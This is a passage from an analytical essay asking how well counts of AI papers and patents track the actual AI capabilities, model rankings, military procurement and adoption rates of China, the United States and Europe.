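Stanford HAI states that US filings often cite Chinese patents and that Chinese filings cite American ones far less, but Fang and colleagues find that Chinese inventors rely more on American patents than American inventors do on Chinese ones. The table supports Fang and colleagues, with Chinese patents citing American ones about five times as often as American patents cite Chinese ones. The direction of the citations in the table is clear because each column adds up to slightly less than the total citations that *Owning the Intelligence* reports for that country's patents, as it should with smaller countries left out. Stanford HAI's data run one year longer, but that could hardly reverse a fivefold difference, so its statement most likely swaps the two countries.

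Fang and colleagues also adjust for how many patents there are to cite. For Chinese patents, their index is

(citations to US patents ÷ US patents available) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available).

A value of 1 means no preference. If Chinese patents made 200 citations to 1,000 American patents and 900 to 3,000 Chinese ones, the index would be 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67, a moderate preference for domestic work. On this measure, Chinese AI patents draw on American technology more than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents draw on Chinese technology less than other American patents do. The index has risen in both directions since about 2005, so the two countries' inventors are still learning from each other.

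### What patents are worth to investors and private firms

*Owning the Intelligence* points to earlier research in which citations, renewals and stock-market reactions often gave conflicting indications of a patent's quality. Fang and colleagues therefore also estimate a patent's value from the unusual movement in its owner's share price around the time of the grant. In both countries, AI patents are worth more on average than other patents in all seven technologies. Average values are lower in China, partly because its stock market and companies are smaller.

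Fang and colleagues argue that this premium is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese companies patent only to collect subsidies. Their argument is reasonable for listed companies. But the method can't be used to value patents held by universities or unlisted firms, and universities are among the largest holders of AI patents in China.

Fang and colleagues look at whether private Chinese companies cite these owners' patents. Their index adjusts for the number of patents in each group, and the three scores always add up to 1, so a company with no preference would give each group a third. The scores are 0.467 for other private companies, 0.321 for state-owned enterprises and 0.212 for universities and research institutes. Private companies therefore favour each other's patents. They cite those of state-owned enterprises about as often as chance would predict, which suggests that these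 patents are far from worthless, and they cite university patents noticeably less. Fang and colleagues add the two state scores together and conclude that private companies are more likely to build on state-sector inventions than on those of other private companies, but the total is 0.533, below the 0.667 expected if companies had no preference.

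## How far papers and patents track working AI systems

Papers and patents mostly record the idea that an AI system starts from. To turn a published method into a working system, someone must pay for computing power, assemble training data and do a great deal of engineering. Companies, government agencies and the public must then put the system to use.

### From an idea to a system in use

Suppose a university team publishes a better way to train language models. A company that wants to use the method needs a data centre full of specialised chips and a huge amount of text. According to Stanford HAI, leading models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), in runs that can last more than 100 days. Engineers have to keep the run going and turn the model into a product, and customers have to change how they work before the product makes much difference.

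A research team's paper describes its method and perhaps a small experiment. If a company patents part of a system, the patent describes that part and names the owner. Neither document shows whether anyone finished the system, how well it works or how many people use it. Some papers do report how much computing power a model needed, but a count of papers doesn't capture that information. Published methods are also open to everyone, and a Chinese team's paper adds to China's total even if an American company with more chips is the first to build something from it.

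CSET warns that research output "is not the same as innovation or technology leadership". When it judges a country's overall position, it also considers patents, investment, the capabilities and market shares of companies, and governance.

Some of these measures reverse the ranking. Stanford HAI puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. This comparison exaggerates the American lead because the Chinese government also invests through state-backed funds, which put an estimated $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023. The estimate doesn't include a separate figure for AI. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, although they vary in size and many do little AI work.

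To study military use, CSET has turned to purchasing records. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), it collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties made up 11 of the 15 most frequent winners. A follow-up by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, *China's Military AI Wish List*, examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA wanted AI to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources, among many other uses.

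CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents China's military contract records as a way to anticipate the country's actions. These records are better evidence of military intentions than papers are, because an army that issues a contract has committed money to a particular use. But a contract doesn't show that the supplier delivered a working system, and secret purchases don't appear in public notices.

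### Rankings of papers and rankings of models

The most direct check on paper and patent counts is to compare them with the AI models each country produces. Stanford HAI uses a list of notable models compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. The figures for China, Europe and the United States are as follows.

| | Share of AI papers, 2024 | Share of citations, 2024 | Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 |
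|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 20.6% | 74.2% | 30 |
| Europe | 11.1% | 19.5% | 3.0% | 2 |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.6% | 12.1% | 50 |

Europe is the clearest evidence against treating citations as a measure of AI capability. It received about 50% more citations than the United States but produced only two notable models, compared with 50 American ones. China, with a citation share close to Europe's, produced 30. Something other than well-cited research must explain most of the difference in model output, and money and computing power are obvious candidates.

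Epoch AI's staff choose the models on its list by hand, and a model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, by its historical significance or by attracting many citations. The count of models is therefore not fully independent of the citation counts it might be used to check. It also gives a minor release the same weight as the best model.

Tests of the best models from each country avoid that last problem. In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model, and by March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI. Other estimates from 2026 vary widely. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi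 K3, which beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of about 3 percent, the smallest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

Results from the end of the year were quite different. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary on why American models are ahead again, reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. It had ranked fourth before late October, when Artificial Analysis revised its index to add real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that it keeps private. Much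 of the fall therefore seems to come from the new tests, not from changes in the models. Qi thinks the revision was reasonable because being able to work alone on long, difficult tasks now matters more than being able to answer questions.

Measures of capability also depend on an analyst's choices, and gaps expressed as percentages are particularly hard to interpret. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. A 100-point lead always means about 1.8 times the odds, but it is 10 percent of a score of 1,000 and 5 percent of a score of 2,000.

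The gap between American and Chinese AI models can be measured in months, as the time since the best American models were as good as the best Chinese one is now. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

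American models were thus ahead overall in late 2026, though nobody has established by how much. Yet ASPI's latest figures in The Strategist show China leading in both machine learning and language processing papers, and a reader with only those figures would expect Chinese language models to be the best in the world. CSET's older count, which showed the United States ahead in both fields, would have been a better guide, but one correct answer is little evidence that its method is better at predicting which country has the best models.

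### What companies don't publish

Companies now build nearly all the leading models, while universities write most of the papers. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and academia alone produced one. In 2024, industry produced 11.5 percent of AI papers and academia 68.1 percent. OpenAI released more notable models in 2025 than any other organisation, with 19, but it isn't among the 15 organisations that Stanford HAI charts as sources of the 100 most-cited papers.

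The number of those 100 most-cited papers credited to industry also fell, from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The 2024 count must leave out papers that companies wrote with universities or other partners, because Google alone had authors on seven of the 100 papers that year and Microsoft on five. Companies may have stopped publishing their best work, but some of the fall could also reflect more joint work or better papers from universities.

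There is firmer evidence that companies have become more secretive about their models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made that code open source for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had none released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data or the training time for several of their largest systems. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they disclose about their models, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year, Stanford HAI reports. In 2025 Helen Toner, now CSET's interim executive director, testified to a House subcommittee about the role of trade secrets in American AI development.

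Outsiders can partly work around this secrecy. Epoch AI estimates the computing power used to train a model from the hardware and how heavily the developer used it, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. By these estimates, American models use more computing power than Chinese ones, though Stanford HAI cautions that nobody can fully confirm this for recent years. When those details are missing, Epoch AI may infer computing power from a model's test scores, but such an estimate can't serve as independent evidence of why the model performs well.

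Secrecy probably lowers the American paper count more than the Chinese one. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models they keep on their own computers. Several of their Chinese competitors release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and DeepSeek published a technical paper with its V4 model.

Counts of papers and patents miss some AI capabilities entirely. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. A discovery like this could matter a great deal to national security. Public rankings of models also miss it, because the companies had not released the models that made it.

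### Research as an early sign of capability

ASPI's response to much of this criticism is that research performance is a "lead indicator" of future capability, as its 2025 update in The Strategist puts it. On that view, American models' being better today doesn't count against the measure.

The rise of Chinese AI fits this reading up to a point. China passed the United States in CSET's count of the top 10 percent of AI papers in 2016, and DeepSeek-R1 matched the best American model about nine years later. People who took the paper counts seriously in the late 2010s would have been less surprised by this than most. Qi also credits Chinese companies' progress to better algorithms, model designs and training methods, which let them approach American performance with fewer chips. A strong research community would help with all of these.

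But Chinese companies also had help from American models. One much-discussed factor is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Qi, American companies are now trying to restrict it, which would force their competitors to rely more on their own data, computing power and original methods. To the extent that distillation explains China's progress, that progress depended on American models rather than on a Chinese lead in papers. If Chinese models keep up after the restrictions take effect, ASPI's case will look stronger.

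The gap may instead be growing because American companies are using AI to develop their next models, as both Qi and the Council on Foreign Relations suggest. If so, access to the best existing model could come to matter more than how many researchers a country has, and paper counts would become a worse guide to AI capability than they were in the 2010s.

Aircraft engines show how long a country can lead in research without leading in products. China's share of the world's high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines rose from almost zero in 2005 to around 75 percent in 2025, according to ASPI's *Research* FAQ page. Yet in a Nature news article by You (2025), *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, David Lin, a strategist at the American non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project, says China's engines still don't match the best American and European ones in performance,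 reliability or durability. He argues that well-cited papers don't necessarily bring engineering skill, manufacturing capacity or commercial success, even in a country with a large industrial base and state-owned aerospace companies.

This example is strong evidence against treating a research lead as a lead in the technology itself. It is weaker evidence against ASPI's actual claim, because a country that published almost nothing on engines in 2005 may need more time. ASPI accepts that China's capability sometimes trails its research, and discussed this in its 2024 report. But ASPI gives no deadline for capability to catch up. If China's engines are still behind in 2035, a defender could again reply that the research needs more time. To be testable, the claim needs an expected delay for each technology, which could be much shorter for software than for jet engines.

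### How widely a country uses AI

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that scholars who assess China's rise pay too much attention to which country produces new advances and too little to diffusion capacity. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) defines diffusion capacity as a state's ability to spread and adopt innovations across its productive processes. A country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at producing innovations than at adopting them.

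How widely a country uses AI could matter more than whether it develops a system first. If a new system makes firms 20 percent more productive but only 5 percent of the economy uses it, total output rises by about 1 percent. If an older system makes firms 10 percent more productive and 40 percent of the economy uses it, output rises by about 4 percent, even if the country wrote none of the papers behind the system.

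The available figures on AI adoption bear little relation to rankings of papers or models. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026, which puts the United States 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 percent. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports figures from an earlier edition of the estimates, 26.3 percent for the United States and 15.4 percent for China. That comparison supports Ding's view that China has a diffusion deficit. But the United States ranks far down the list despite having the best models, so it may have a diffusion deficit too.

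These estimates are rough. Microsoft starts from activity on more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for devices it has no data on. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in parts of China, which makes the Chinese figure less certain. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day at work. A survey of firms would test Ding's argument better than a count of users, because the argument concerns productive use across the economy.

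How much weight diffusion deserves depends on the kind of power being considered. Ding's case is strong for long-run economic growth. For some military and intelligence purposes, though, a single system may be enough. An agency that can break an adversary's codes gains the advantage even if nobody else in the country uses AI. In that case, who has the best model matters more than how widely AI is used, and the best model may be one the public never sees.

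No published study appears to test whether a country's share of AI papers or patents predicts how well its models perform or how widely people there use AI some years later. AI alone may offer too few cases for a convincing test, since only two countries regularly compete for the best model. A researcher could instead compare past research leads with later market shares across the 74 technologies that ASPI follows. The test would have to account for investment, because a government that pays for research in a technology may also pay for the factories.
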